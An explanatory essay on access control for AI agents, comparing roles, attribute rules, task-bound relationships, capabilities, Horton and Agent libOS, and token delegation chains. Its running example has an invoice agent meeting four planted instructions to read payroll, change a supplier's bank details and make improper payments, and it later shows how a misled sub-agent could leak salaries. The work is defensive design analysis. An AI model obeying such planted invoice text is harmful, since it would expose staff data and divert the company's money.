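Companies that rely on roles commonly either let an agent use the role of the person it serves or give it a service role of its own. The table shows what happens to the four planted instructions under each arrangement, and under two ways of combining the roles.

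| Call the model makes | Dana's role | Agent's service role | Both roles active in one session | Each role must permit the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read payroll | refuse | allow | allow | refuse |
| Enter new bank details for X | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Pay €1,500 to Y | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Pay €1,900 to X on an inflated invoice | allow | allow | allow | allow |

Either role alone lets through three of the four calls. Activating both in one session lets through all four, because P(s) is the union of the two roles' permissions. The agent's role adds payroll, and Dana's adds the bank details. To get the intersection, the enforcement point has to check each role separately and allow a call only if both permit it.

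RBAC is compatible with requiring two separate approvals. Sandhu and colleagues note that it can run alongside mandatory controls, which depend on security labels, and discretionary controls, which an object's owner sets. Where all three apply, access requires permission from each. However, Sandhu and colleagues did not define a way to intersect two roles within a session.

An administrator could try to build the intersection into the role hierarchy by placing a new role below both "finance clerk" and "invoice agent". Both senior roles inherit everything in the new role, so the new role can never contain a permission that either of them lacks. But if somebody later adds a payroll permission to it by mistake, the system accepts the change and gives that permission to every finance clerk.

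Even a correct intersection of the two roles would still allow the payment to Y, which only a limit on the job can stop.

### How many roles would it take?

Grouping staff into roles leaves fewer combinations to list than naming every user, but the number still multiplies if a service accepts only one role with each request. A company with 10 staff roles, 15 agents and 20 types of job would need up to

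10 × 15 × 20 = 3,000 combined roles.

Intersecting three separate sets would take only

10 + 15 + 20 = 45 definitions.

A sixteenth agent would add up to 200 combined roles in the first case and one definition in the second.

The figure of 3,000 is a maximum, because many staff will never use most of the agents and some combinations would have identical permissions. Even 3,000 roles would not be unheard of. Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that large systems could have hundreds or thousands of roles, though they called managing them "a formidable task". I would worry more about keeping the combinations up to date. When the company withdraws a permission from finance clerks, somebody must check up to 300 combined roles that include the finance clerk's rights, whereas with separate definitions they would change only one.

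The count also holds only if a type of job is specific enough to define a role. Dana's job concerns one supplier and one month, so a company with 100 suppliers could need 100 versions of the invoice-paying role, and more if each version were also limited to one month. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* makes the same objection, saying that roles multiply into separate definitions for each resource when agents work across documents and workspaces.

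Somebody still has to write the 15 agent definitions. For staff, a company can use role mining, which looks for patterns in its records of who has which permissions. A new agent has no such records. *PRISM* (2026) instead proposes withholding some of the agent's tools and checking whether it can still complete its tasks. In its tests, this method cut the permissions in each role by 78.3%, and the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

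### Rules about attributes

Attribute-based access control avoids much of the multiplication of roles by basing access on properties of the requester, the resource and the circumstances. A company could allow a payment if the user works in finance and the supplier is approved and matches the one recorded for the job. That one rule would replace 100 roles for individual suppliers.

Some recent agent designs add such conditions to ordinary roles. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system first checks whether a role may use a tool and then filters the results by the agent's place in the organisation. An agent working as the manager of Store A may use a tool that can search all support tickets, but it receives only Store A's. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lets teams restrict the arguments of a call. One sample role allows a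 network operator's agent to query data centres whose names start with any of three prefixes. The design also caps each agent's permissions, whatever roles the agent inherits, and limits how often it may use each tool.

Attribute rules can express the whole three-principal rule if every request carries reliable information about the user, the agent and the job, but that reliability is difficult to achieve. If the model supplies the name of the job's supplier, a planted instruction can make it write "Y" in both the payment and the job's description, and the two will match. The enforcement software therefore has to take the supplier's name from a record that the model cannot change. Something must also create that record when the job starts and invalidate it when the job ends. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* points out that neither roles nor attribute rules have a built-in concept of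 a task with a lifetime.

### Tying a tool to a job

Relationship-based access control stores facts about how principals and resources are connected. OpenFGA records each fact as a tuple of a principal, a relation and an object, such as "this agent is a member of that project". OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* makes the task a principal too. Applied to Dana's invoices, one of its models would work as follows:

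1. When the job starts, the finance application writes two tuples. The first links the job to the invoice agent, and the second permits the job to call the payment tool.
2. Before each call, the application asks OpenFGA whether this job may call the tool, and states which agent is making the call.
3. OpenFGA applies the definition `can_call: [task] and task from calling_agent`. The job must have permission to call the tool, and it must also be linked to the calling agent. If another agent tries to use Dana's job, the answer is no.
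4. When the job ends, the application deletes both tuples, which removes the job's permission.

OpenFGA can also limit a grant to one resource within a tool, such as a single Slack channel. Dana's company could treat X as such a resource, which would block the payment to Y. A grant can expire after ten minutes or two calls, for example, but the application must supply the current time or the call count. A user can also widen a grant by choosing "always allow this". The permission then covers all of the agent's tasks in all sessions, which makes it a standing right again.

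The "and" in the definition produces an intersection, but it covers less than the three-principal rule requires. It checks that the agent is working on this job, not what the agent or Dana may do in general. OpenFGA tells developers to check the user's access separately, and its *Modeling Agents as Principals* suggests checking the user and the agent together in one batch. To apply the full rule, the application would have to check Dana, the agent and the job, and go ahead only if all three checks passed. OpenFGA will not add a check that the developer forgets.

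Auth0, which sells a managed authorisation service of the same kind, gives a simpler example. A user, Carla, asks a scheduling agent to arrange a meeting with the design team. Before the agent acts, the application uses a language model to select the tools the request needs, in this case the one that creates calendar events. The application then records that Carla initiated the task, that the scheduler is working on it, and that the task may use the calendar tool. It checks that Carla started the task and that the scheduler may call the tool. If the agent follows a planted instruction to send a Slack message, the second check fails. Once the meeting is in the calendar, the application deletes all three records.

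This example identifies the user, the agent and the job, but only the job's permissions affect the decision. The system checks that Carla started the task, but not whether she has the right to use the calendar. If Dana's company gave the same model its loosely written template, the agent could read payroll and change X's bank details, because the template allows both.

The second check also has a gap because it tests whether the scheduler may call a tool, but not for which task. Suppose the scheduler is arranging Carla's meeting while it works on another task that does include Slack. The check will then allow a Slack call even if the call came from an instruction planted in Carla's request. Tasks that overlap in time therefore share their tool permissions. A finished task's permissions can also remain available if the application fails to delete its records, a failure that Auth0 warns developers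 to handle. OpenFGA's version avoids this sharing by including the task in the check.

### Authorisation that follows the work

Sandhu and colleagues deliberately left control over the sequence of steps in a task out of RBAC. Roles alone do not control, for example, the sequence of steps that a purchase requisition must pass through before it becomes an order. Thomas and Sandhu (1997) took up this problem in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* and developed an early version of what OpenFGA and Auth0 now offer for agents. They argued that unless permissions were tied to the progress of the work, systems would grant them too early or too late and would probably leave them on long after the work had finished. An administrator could not prevent this by hand across every running workflow.

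Thomas and Sandhu's basic unit is the authorisation-step, which corresponds to a signature on a paper form. All sales clerks may be entitled to sign sales orders, but one clerk, Tom, signs order 1208, and his signature activates certain permissions for a limited time. A classical permission combines a subject, an object and an action. They add the permission's remaining uses, its validity and the authorisation-step it belongs to.

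An authorisation-step is dormant until a task invokes it. If processing succeeds, the step becomes valid and its permissions become active. Each action uses up some of the step's allowance, and the step becomes invalid when the allowance runs out or the step is revoked. A valid step can also be put on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them. Unlike in Auth0's example, each step has its own set of permissions, so a permission activated for one piece of work cannot be used for another.

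If Dana's job had permission for only one payment to X, the agent could not pay a duplicate invoice afterwards. Dana could also pause the job while she asked X about a suspicious amount. But the inflated invoice would still go through if the agent paid it first and nobody intervened, because the permission limits the number of payments, not the amount.

Thomas and Sandhu's model represents both the work and the person who authorises it, but it has no separate set of rights for the program that does the work. They presented it as a conceptual framework and were still building a prototype, so their paper has no evidence of how well the model worked in practice.

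### Why companies keep roles anyway

Despite these gaps, roles have an advantage over short-lived grants because people can review them. Sandhu and colleagues say that finding out who has a proper role should be about as easy as finding out what it permits. They also cite a study of 28 organisations in which the permissions attached to roles changed more slowly than the people assigned to them. An auditor who reads the definition of "finance clerk" every quarter can expect it to describe what finance clerks could do for most of that quarter. A grant that lasts ten minutes is too brief for an auditor to usefully approve, so auditors have to review the template or software that produced it instead.

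*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends using roles as an upper limit on the tools an agent can use, and choosing a narrower set for each step of a task. In the paper's example, an agent with the role DataReader cannot write files or send messages, even if its plan mistakenly includes those actions, so the company has some protection when a language model selects the wrong tools. Roles are also useful, according to the paper, because a company can reuse them across agents and log which role an agent was using.

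Many of the systems that agents use already enforce roles. Del Rosario and colleagues mention Kubernetes, which manages software across groups of machines, and the access policies of Amazon's cloud. A company cannot make an outside service such as Slack recognise jobs as principals. OpenFGA advises companies to control access to the tools and resources in front of such a service, so that the agent can do less than its Slack credential would allow. An agent that gets around this check can still do whatever the credential permits.

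*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* also gives a rough idea of how much protection roles provide. It compares several controls against an agent that holds all 15 permissions in the synthetic company, and gives dangerous permissions more weight.

| Control | Permissions left, on average | Reduction in weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Department role | 11.4 of 15 | 27.9% |
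| Classifier that selects permissions from the task's text | 2.4 of 15 | 84.2% |
| Both | 2.4 of 15 | 84.4% |

The classifier narrows access far more than the roles do, but it also leaves more tasks without a permission they need. This happened in 23 of the 100 test tasks with both controls in place, and in only 5 of the full set of 600 tasks with roles alone. The reduction in access counts every permission removed, including those the agent should have kept, so a control that removed everything would score 100%.

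Adding the role to the classifier appears almost pointless here, and the tasks needed both of the permissions it removed. But the test included only legitimate tasks. A role should be most useful when somebody has tampered with the task's text, because *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* expects the classifier to grant whatever permissions a poisoned description lists.

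### How Microsoft and AWS use roles for agents

In guidance published in July 2026, Microsoft recommends keeping roles but basing them on small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of the organisation chart. Each agent should also have a dedicated identity with a named owner and a stated purpose. When a workflow needs more access, the agent should receive an additional role or a short-lived token until the workflow ends.

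Microsoft prefers giving an agent temporary access over creating a new identity for every task, because a stable identity is easier to manage. The job therefore appears as a period of extra access rather than as a principal. This can reproduce the problem in Auth0's example, because a role activated for one workflow may also be available to another that the agent runs under the same identity. A token that works for only one workflow would avoid this. Microsoft does warn about roles that seem harmless individually but become dangerous together, for instance when an agent can reach email, files, tickets and code.

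Microsoft's guidance is less definite about where the user fits in. Microsoft advises companies to log the person the agent acted for, and to establish whether the agent uses its own rights, a user's delegated rights or a mixture. Logging Dana's name would not keep payroll data from her unless the payroll system also checked her rights, which would fit Microsoft's advice that every service recheck authorisation on each call.

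*Agent identity and permission management*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines the user's function more clearly by requiring the user's permissions to limit an agent that acts on the user's behalf. It also treats it as a mistake to let the agent assume the user's role, because the log then no longer distinguishes the agent from the user and the agent gains all of the user's permissions. The first objection applies to Harness's design, but the second applies only partly, because each run gets only some of the user's permissions.

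AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes how to use roles to separate agents from human users. Each type of agent has its own role in AWS's access-control service, IAM, and company-wide policies prevent agents from taking on roles meant for staff. When an agent works for someone, it carries a signed token that identifies both the agent and the user. The service that receives the token can then check the user's rights, so the agent doesn't need the user's login.

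But IAM cannot perform that check alone. AWS notes that an application's users often have no AWS identity, so the application has to check what they may do. In Dana's case, the agent's role could prevent changes to bank details, but the payroll application would have to read her name from the token and refuse her request.

The closest equivalent in AWS to a job identity is a session policy, which limits a set of temporary credentials to part of a role's permissions. Companies can also add conditions on time, region and network. A session policy can restrict a run to certain files in Amazon's storage, but AWS has no record of which supplier Dana wanted to pay, so the finance application must restrict the payment to that supplier.

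| Design | User | Agent | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | name in the log; rights checked if the company uses delegated access | dedicated identity with its own roles | temporary role or short-lived token |
| AWS | signed claim, for the receiving service to check | IAM role for each type of agent | session policy on temporary credentials |
| OpenFGA | principal, in a separate check | principal with its own permissions, and a link to the job | principal with its own permissions |
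| Auth0's example | recorded as the person who started the task | recorded as working on the task | holds the permissions that decide the call |

A company that already uses roles could apply the three-principal rule without replacing them. Roles such as "finance clerk" and "invoice agent" work well for limits that stay the same over hundreds of jobs. The company would need to add a record for each job, with the supplier, the month and an expiry time, and an enforcement point that checks Dana's role, the agent's role and the job separately. One template for paying invoices could produce all of those records, without any new staff roles.

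## How would a capability system handle the same calls?

With roles, attributes or relationships, the enforcement point checks each request against a record of who may do what. In a capability system, the request itself carries the right to use the resource. Dana's job can pay X if it holds a capability for doing so, but it has no way to request payroll without a capability for payroll.

### What a capability is

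*Early Capability Architectures* dates the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in their design for a computer that would run many people's programs at once. Each running computation had its own list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it. Programs never handled the pointers. To use an object, a program gave the number of an entry in its list, and the core of the operating system looked up the entry.

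A program cannot forge a capability because any number it supplies can only select from what the list already contains. Memory-safe programming languages prevent forgery by not letting a program turn a number or text into a reference to an object.

A capability system also combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. A program can refer to the payroll file only through a reference that already carries the right to use it, whereas under an access-control list, anyone can name the file and the system then checks whether they may open it.

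A program can obtain such a reference in only a few ways. Whoever starts the program can supply some, and a program that creates an object gets a capability for it. Otherwise, the program must receive the capability from another program that holds it and also has a capability for reaching the recipient. The sender may pass on a weaker version, such as permission to run some code without reading it, but never a stronger one. Attenuation is the name for this rule that delegated rights may be narrowed but never widened. (The word "capability" has other uses in this field. In CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, it means a label on data.)

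### The compiler with capabilities

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records because a user could give it the name BILL and the operating system would then apply the compiler's own rights. With capabilities, the same request goes as follows:

1. The administrator gives the compiler a capability for writing the statistics file, and nothing else in that directory.
2. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for writing a particular file, where before they gave it a name.
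3. The compiler writes the debugging output through the user's capability and the statistics through its own.
4. A user who wants to overwrite BILL would have to hand over a capability for BILL. Ordinary users don't have one.

The University of Texas lecture slides on the confused deputy show how to do this on Unix. A separate launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, the number a Unix program uses to refer to an open file. If the user names BILL, the launcher fails to open it and the compiler receives no descriptor.

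Capabilities also avoid the problem with a strict intersection of rights, which would have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics. In a capability system, the compiler writes them with its own capability, whatever the user's rights are. A program's capabilities add up, much like the permissions of several roles in one session. This is safe because the compiler uses each capability only for its intended purpose.

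### The dispute over *Capability Myths Demolished*

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues against three common beliefs about capabilities: that they are equivalent to access-control lists, that they can't be stopped from spreading, and that they can't be revoked.

The belief that access-control lists and capabilities are equivalent comes from the access matrix, whose rows and columns hold the same information. Miller and colleagues object that the matrix shows rights at one moment and leaves out the rules for changing them. They also point out that an access-control list has to name its principals, and somebody has to keep those names up to date. This is difficult when principals constantly appear and disappear, so such systems usually group all of a person's programs under one account. A capability system can treat every running program as a separate principal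 because no list has to name it.

A job that lasts ten minutes is the kind of principal that "Capability Myths Demolished" describes. The 2003 paper reports no known list-based system that treated individual processes as separate principals. OpenFGA's short-lived task records suggest that the difference between list-based and capability systems has since narrowed on this point.

The second belief is that capabilities spread without control. It goes back to Earl Boebert's 1984 argument about two levels of secrecy. Bob works at the upper level. He may read files at the lower level but must not write to them, because he could leak secrets. Alice works at the lower level and holds a capability for writing a file there. She stores that capability in the file. When Bob reads the file, he gets the capability and can now write to the lower level.

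Miller and colleagues accept the logic of Boebert's attack but reject its assumption that capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems keep the two apart, so reading a file's data does not give Bob any capabilities stored in it. If the system lets no capability cross between the levels, Bob can read Alice's file without gaining the right to write to it. They concede that the attack works wherever capabilities are just bits that the system cannot tell from other data.

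If a developer puts a secret access token in the text that an AI agent's model reads, the model can copy the token into an email, and an attacker can plant an instruction telling it to do so. The host should therefore keep the job's capabilities outside the model and let the model refer to them by a tool name or an entry number, as programs did in the 1966 design.

Miller and colleagues rely on a method for revoking rights that David Redell described in 1974. Suppose Dana's manager gives her access to the payment service through a forwarder, a small program that passes on each of her requests, and keeps a separate capability for switching the forwarder off. Dana's job receives a narrower capability that goes through the same forwarder. If the manager switches the forwarder off at 9:04, Dana and the job both keep their capabilities, but neither can reach the payment service.

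The job also gains nothing if Dana gets access to payroll at 9:04, unless somebody passes it that capability. Capabilities therefore produce the same results that the three-principal rule needed a live check to produce. But the manager must install the forwarder beforehand. If Dana had received a direct capability for the payment service, the manager could not take it back.

Miller and colleagues trace the beliefs about spreading and revocation to a popular comparison between capabilities and keys. Anyone can copy a key and give the copy away, and if capabilities worked that way, both beliefs would be true. An ordinary bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, does behave a lot like a key. Calling such a token a capability doesn't give a product the protections that the paper defends.

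The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, according to *Notice of New Thread*, a mailing-list message by Miller (2003). Frantz (2015), in a message to another mailing list titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by extending the capability model to fill each gap. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, attribute the supposed impossibility proofs to a method that looks only at which program has access to what. Such a method would miss the forwarder's ability to cut Dana off, because that depends on how the forwarder behaves.

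Leichter's complaint has some merit when applied to revocation, because a forwarder helps only if someone installed it beforehand. The complaint seems weaker when applied to confinement. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that any capability system can enforce confinement if it controls the movement of capabilities separately from the movement of data.

### Dana's invoices with capabilities

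Dana's finance application holds her capabilities for reading invoices, editing supplier records and paying approved suppliers. When she asks the agent to pay the September invoices from X, the application derives two narrower capabilities, one for reading those invoices and one for paying X. The job starts with only these two, so it has no ambient authority.

If an invoice contains the four planted instructions, the model can carry out only the last, to pay X €1,900 on an inflated invoice, because the job has no reference to payroll, the supplier records or Y. If the application selects the correct capabilities, the result is the same as under the three-principal rule but needs only one set of rights.

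Suppose Dana now wants the agent to pay September invoices from both X and Y, and to correct X's postal address. The application adds a capability for paying Y and one for editing X's record.

| Call the model makes | Job for X's invoices only | Broader job |
|---|---|---|
| Read payroll | impossible | impossible |
| Enter new bank details for X | impossible | goes through |
| Pay €1,500 to Y | impossible | goes through |
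| Pay €1,900 to X on an inflated invoice | goes through | goes through |

The job can't reach payroll because Dana has no payroll capability to pass to it. This holds only if the agent's program doesn't supply one of its own. If the program kept the payroll capability it uses for the head of payroll in the same list as Dana's capabilities, the job would hold both and the first call would also go through.

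Under the three-principal rule, the agent's own set of rights blocks the change of bank details in every job. A pure capability system has no such set, so Dana, who may edit supplier records, can pass that right to any program she can reach. The company could prevent this by giving her a capability that requires her to confirm each change in person, or one that covers addresses but not bank details. Either way, somebody would have to foresee the problem and build the restriction into the capability, then do the same for every other right that agents should not receive.

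### Choosing the wrong capability

A program that uses capabilities can still be a confused deputy, and Miller and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In their simplified version of Hardy's story, the compiler has its own key to the billing file, BILL, for recording charges and receives another key from the user for the debugging output. A badly written compiler that tries every key until one fits can still overwrite the billing records. To avoid this, the program has to remember what each key is for, as if it had labelled each one when it received it.

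This is easy for a compiler because a programmer decides once which capability goes with which output. A language model chooses again at every call, after reading the invoices. In Dana's broader job, a planted line such as "X now collects its payments through Y" gives the model no new rights, but it can lead the model to use the capability for paying Y on X's invoice. This would be the confused deputy problem again, within a single job, because the model would be misusing a genuine capability that Dana meant the job to have.

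*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot become a confused deputy if its authority is the intersection of the capabilities held along the chain of delegation. That claim seems too strong. In the GitHub demonstration, the owner and the agent both had the right to read the private repositories, so the intersection of their rights included that access. An intersection usefully limits the harm a confused agent can do, but the agent can still be tricked into misusing any authority it has left.

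Dana's application could reduce the problem by splitting the request into three jobs, one for each supplier's invoices and one for the address. Text planted in X's invoice would then reach a model that holds no capability for paying Y or changing a record. The application could also keep the model from choosing the payee by offering a payment tool that accepts an invoice number and finds the payee in the original purchase order. Neither method fully solves the problem if Dana wants the agent to compare the two suppliers' invoices and pay whichever is overdue. That job needs both capabilities at once, and the text of one invoice can influence how the model treats the other.

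### Horton and the question of who acted

A capability works for whoever presents it, so the payment service doesn't need to know whether Dana, her agent or some other program sent a request. This makes delegation simple, but leaves the service with a poor log of who did what. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) describes the inability to keep such a record as a criticism of capabilities that nobody had refuted.

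Miller, Donnelley and Karp argue that a system needs to limit damage in advance and also to cut off whoever keeps causing it. A wiki does both. Visitors can edit pages but not the page history, so the operators can restore what a vandal has damaged and then suspend the vandal's access. Capabilities are good at limiting damage in advance. For cutting off whoever keeps causing it, the three propose a protocol called Horton.

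Horton places two small programs on each connection, a proxy at the sender's end and a stub at the receiver's. The proxy knows who is responsible for the service, and the stub knows who is responsible for the requests. Applied to Dana's case, with her application, the agent and the payment service as three parties that do not trust one another, delegation works like this:

1. Dana's application asks the agent to pay the invoices and includes its own reference to the payment service.
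2. The application's proxy intercepts the message. It does not forward the reference, but tells the payment service that the application wants to share access with the agent.
3. The payment service creates a new stub marked with the agent's identity, seals it for the agent and returns the sealed package.
4. The proxy sends the package on with the original request. The agent's own stub opens it and creates a proxy marked with the payment service's identity.
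5. When the agent pays X, the payment service records the agent as responsible. If the agent misbehaves, the service can shut off the new stub without affecting Dana's own access.

The package must be sealed because it passes through Dana's application. If the application could use the new stub, it could send payments that the service would attribute to the agent. An ordinary seal would prevent that, but the application could still substitute its own stub and present it as the payment service's. The agent would then attribute whatever the application did to the payment service.

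Horton closes this gap by sealing a function in the package instead of the stub. The agent calls the function with a return address that only the payment service can unseal. If the package came from the payment service, the function delivers the stub to that address. If the application forged the package, the application cannot unseal the address, and the agent receives nothing.

Developers can add Horton between existing programs without changing them. Miller, Donnelley and Karp published implementations in Java and in E, a language built around capabilities. The protocol assumes that Dana's application already has secure connections to the agent and the payment service. At first, the payment service has only the application's claim that the agent is a separate party. Miller, Donnelley and Karp say the service should hold the agent responsible instead of the application only once it believes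 the agent is not a pseudonym for the application.

Each stub carries a single identity. To record all three names in the three-principal model, a company could give every job its own identity and log each introduction. The payment service could then identify Dana's application as the introducer of this job, and a separate record could link the job to the invoice agent. Horton allows additional checks at the points where it logs messages. If the payment service used these checks to look up whether Dana may still pay suppliers, it would combine capabilities with an access-control list.

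### The admission rule in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working system that combines capabilities with other checks. The system sits between a language model and the resources it uses. It is meant for long-running agents that change as they run, for example by writing new tools for themselves or starting other agents. These changes can greatly increase the number of things an agent can ask for, but Zhang intends that they never increase what it is authorised to do to existing resources.

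Each agent runs as a process p with its own capabilities C_p and, where the operator has written one, a task manifest M_p that sets an upper limit on its authority. Agent libOS admits a request r only if

OpAdmit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(C_p, r) ∧ ceiling(M_p, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

The sign ∧ means "and", so all six terms must hold. The last column of this table applies each term to a request that Dana's agent might make and the other five terms could allow.

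| Term | Requirement | Request that fails only this term |
|---|---|---|
| live(p) | the process is a live one | paying X from a process that has already finished |
| cap(C_p, r) | the process holds a capability for this operation on this resource | paying Y when the manifest permits it but nobody granted the capability |
| ceiling(M_p, r) | the task's manifest permits the operation | paying Y with a capability for all approved suppliers, in a task limited to X |
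| policyOrHuman(p, r) | a fixed policy allows it or a person approves it | changing bank details after Dana has declined to approve it |
| budget(p, r) | enough of the budget remains | a 101st tool call in a process limited to 100 |
| primitive(r) | the request runs as a defined operation that checks the exact resource | paying X through a general-purpose script |

Each term covers a different condition, so none can replace another. Dana's approval of a payment to Y does not create the missing capability, and neither does a permissive manifest. The budget limits how much the process may do but does not authorise any action, however much of it remains. When a request has to wait for a person, Agent libOS checks the process, resource, arguments and manifest again after the approval, in case something has changed.

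The last term deals with requests whose meaning is hard to determine. Zhang's example is Git, the program that tracks changes to source code. Git's options and settings can make it run other programs or send data to a different server, so approving the "git" command alone allows much more than it appears to. Agent libOS instead offers a fixed set of Git operations and doesn't let the model supply arbitrary arguments. It also checks the repository's identity on every call.

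The formula makes the ceiling look more dependable than it is. The ceiling binds only if the operator has written a manifest for the process or for another process from which its manifest derives. Otherwise, Agent libOS creates a default record, and the operator can later grant the process capabilities beyond it. The format is also easy to get wrong, because omitting the field for permitted effects adds no restriction, while entering an empty list blocks all effects.

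Agent libOS's capabilities differ in two ways from those that Miller, Yee and Shapiro defend. Each names its holder, so Agent libOS can attribute a call to a process without Horton. The model can also name resources it has no right to use. According to Zhang, a request specifies an operation and a resource, and Agent libOS looks for a match among the process's capabilities. The model apparently does not have to choose which capability to use. If so, the rights within a process are still ambient. Hardy's compiler would then overwrite BILL if its process held a capability for that file and a user supplied the name.

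The process is fairly similar to a job in the three-principal model, and the stored image that defines its prompt and tools resembles the agent. An image can list the capabilities it needs, but listing them does not grant them. None of the six terms includes a check of the user's rights. With Dana's loosely written template as the manifest, the agent could read payroll if the operator had given its process that capability to do work for the head of payroll. To prevent this, the operator would have to check Dana's rights when granting capabilities or write the check into the policy.

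### How Zhang tested the rule

Zhang's main test consists of 33 scripted tasks, each with a list of allowed and forbidden effects. The tasks cover files, shell commands, Git and remote services, as well as attempts to gain rights by creating tools or processes. The test uses no language model. A script makes the same requests every time, and the test records what the software allows.

The full system completed all 33 tasks safely. It performed 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, and it refused none of the 119 allowed attempts. Zhang ran the same tasks with simpler controls and with individual protections removed.

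| System | Tasks that stayed safe | Unauthorised effects, out of all performed | Allowed attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called directly | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation before calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed categories of permitted tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the operation | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
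| Without separation of processes' namespaces | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without attenuation when a process copies itself | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The first three rows are deliberately simple controls that Zhang built for comparison, so they are weak evidence about commercial products. The last three are more informative. Removing attenuation let one unauthorised effect through, which supports the claim that a new process must not receive more rights than its parent. Removing approval at the operation let none through, although one task then failed to finish. Zhang did not remove the ceiling or the budget. The tests therefore only partly support the argument that every term in the rule is necessary, which rests mostly on the design.

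A planted instruction also cannot trick a script into picking the wrong capability. Zhang acknowledges that hostile text may still lead a model to take a harmful action that its task permits. Agent libOS does not isolate programs the way an operating system does. If the operator lets an agent run a shell or another ordinary program, that program can use the rights of the account it runs under without going through the six checks.

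Zhang also ran the system 42 times with a real language model, always in the same configuration. Twelve of those runs covered four kinds of work, three times each: maintaining a code repository, issuing a partial refund through a customer website, reconciling conflicting sources and analysing data. The refund and research tasks included planted instructions. All twelve runs stayed safe and achieved their goals, but a system that failed one run in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time, if the runs were independent. Zhang warns that the results describe this model and configuration and are not rates for a wider population.

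The other 30 runs compared two ways of showing tools to the model, with the same limits on its authority. One gave the model a short list and let it load more tools as needed, while the other gave it almost the entire set from the start. The model reached the intended result in all 15 runs of each kind, but only 13 of each were correct in every respect, including choosing the right tools and ending properly. The short list reduced the text sent to the model from about 104,000 to 71,000 tokens per run (a token is a word or part of one), but increased the average number of calls from 3.7 to 6.6.

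## What happens to identity and rights when one agent passes work to another?

When Zhang let a process copy itself without narrowing the copy's rights, one unauthorised effect got through. Companies face the same problem whenever agents hand work to other agents. A planning agent may split Dana's request into parts and give each part to a sub-agent, which then acts for her without having dealt with her.

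### A chain of three

Suppose Dana asks a planning agent to pay X's invoices, and the planning agent asks a sub-agent to read them and report the amounts. Several departments use the same sub-agent, so it has wide standing rights. In a simplified version, Dana (U), the planning agent (A₁) and the sub-agent (A₂) have these rights:

U = {read X's invoices, read Y's invoices, pay X, change X's bank details}

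A₁ = {read X's invoices, read Y's invoices, pay X, read payroll}

A₂ = {read X's invoices, read Y's invoices, change X's bank details, read payroll}

While it works for Dana, the planning agent can use only the rights it shares with her:

U ∩ A₁ = {read X's invoices, read Y's invoices, pay X}

The sub-agent can use only the part of this that its own set also contains:

U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ = {read X's invoices, read Y's invoices}

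The hand-over also starts a new job. If that job permits only reading X's invoices, the sub-agent has one operation left.

Attenuation requires each set of delegated rights to be a subset of the one before it. If Dana holds K₀, the planning agent receives K₁ and the sub-agent receives K₂, then K₂ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₀. Taking an intersection at every step guarantees this, however broad the sub-agent's standing rights are.

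The guarantee fails if the sub-agent logs in with its own account, because the services then check only A₂. An instruction planted in one of X's invoices could make the sub-agent read payroll and include the salaries in its report to the planning agent, where Dana might see them. It could also make the sub-agent change X's bank details, which the company had deliberately kept out of the planning agent's reach. In both cases, the services' logs would record only the sub-agent.

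Strict attenuation can also block useful work. People often hand a task to a specialist because the specialist is allowed to do something they are not. If the company wants only a payment agent to pay suppliers, the planning agent has no payment right to pass on, and the intersection leaves the payment agent unable to pay anyone. Giving the planning agent that right would fix the problem but would be risky, because that agent reads text from outside the company. Dana's application could instead start a separate job for the payment agent and directly give it the right to pay X. The planning agent would then supply only the invoice numbers.

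### What the token records

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet technical standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how to pass authority from one service to another. A program presents the token it holds to an authorisation server and receives a new one for the next service. If it presents only the user's token, the new token lets it impersonate the user. If it also presents a token that identifies itself, the server can issue one that names both the user and the program.

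The new token names the user in its main part and the program now acting in an entry called `act`. Earlier programs appear inside that entry, nested one within another. Dana's chain would look like this:

```
{ "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "sub-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" } } }
```

The innermost name has no effect on access. The standard requires a service to consider only the token's main entries and the current actor, and it describes earlier actors as "informational only".

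Dana and the sub-agent are both allowed to change X's bank details, but the planning agent is not. A service that checks only Dana and the sub-agent will therefore allow the change. The planning agent's limit has to take effect earlier, when the authorisation server issues the sub-agent's token. The server could leave bank details out of the `scope` entry, which lists what the token permits. The standard suggests using scopes and short token lifetimes to prevent abuse, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* points out that a program can request and receive scopes that an earlier member of the chain never had.

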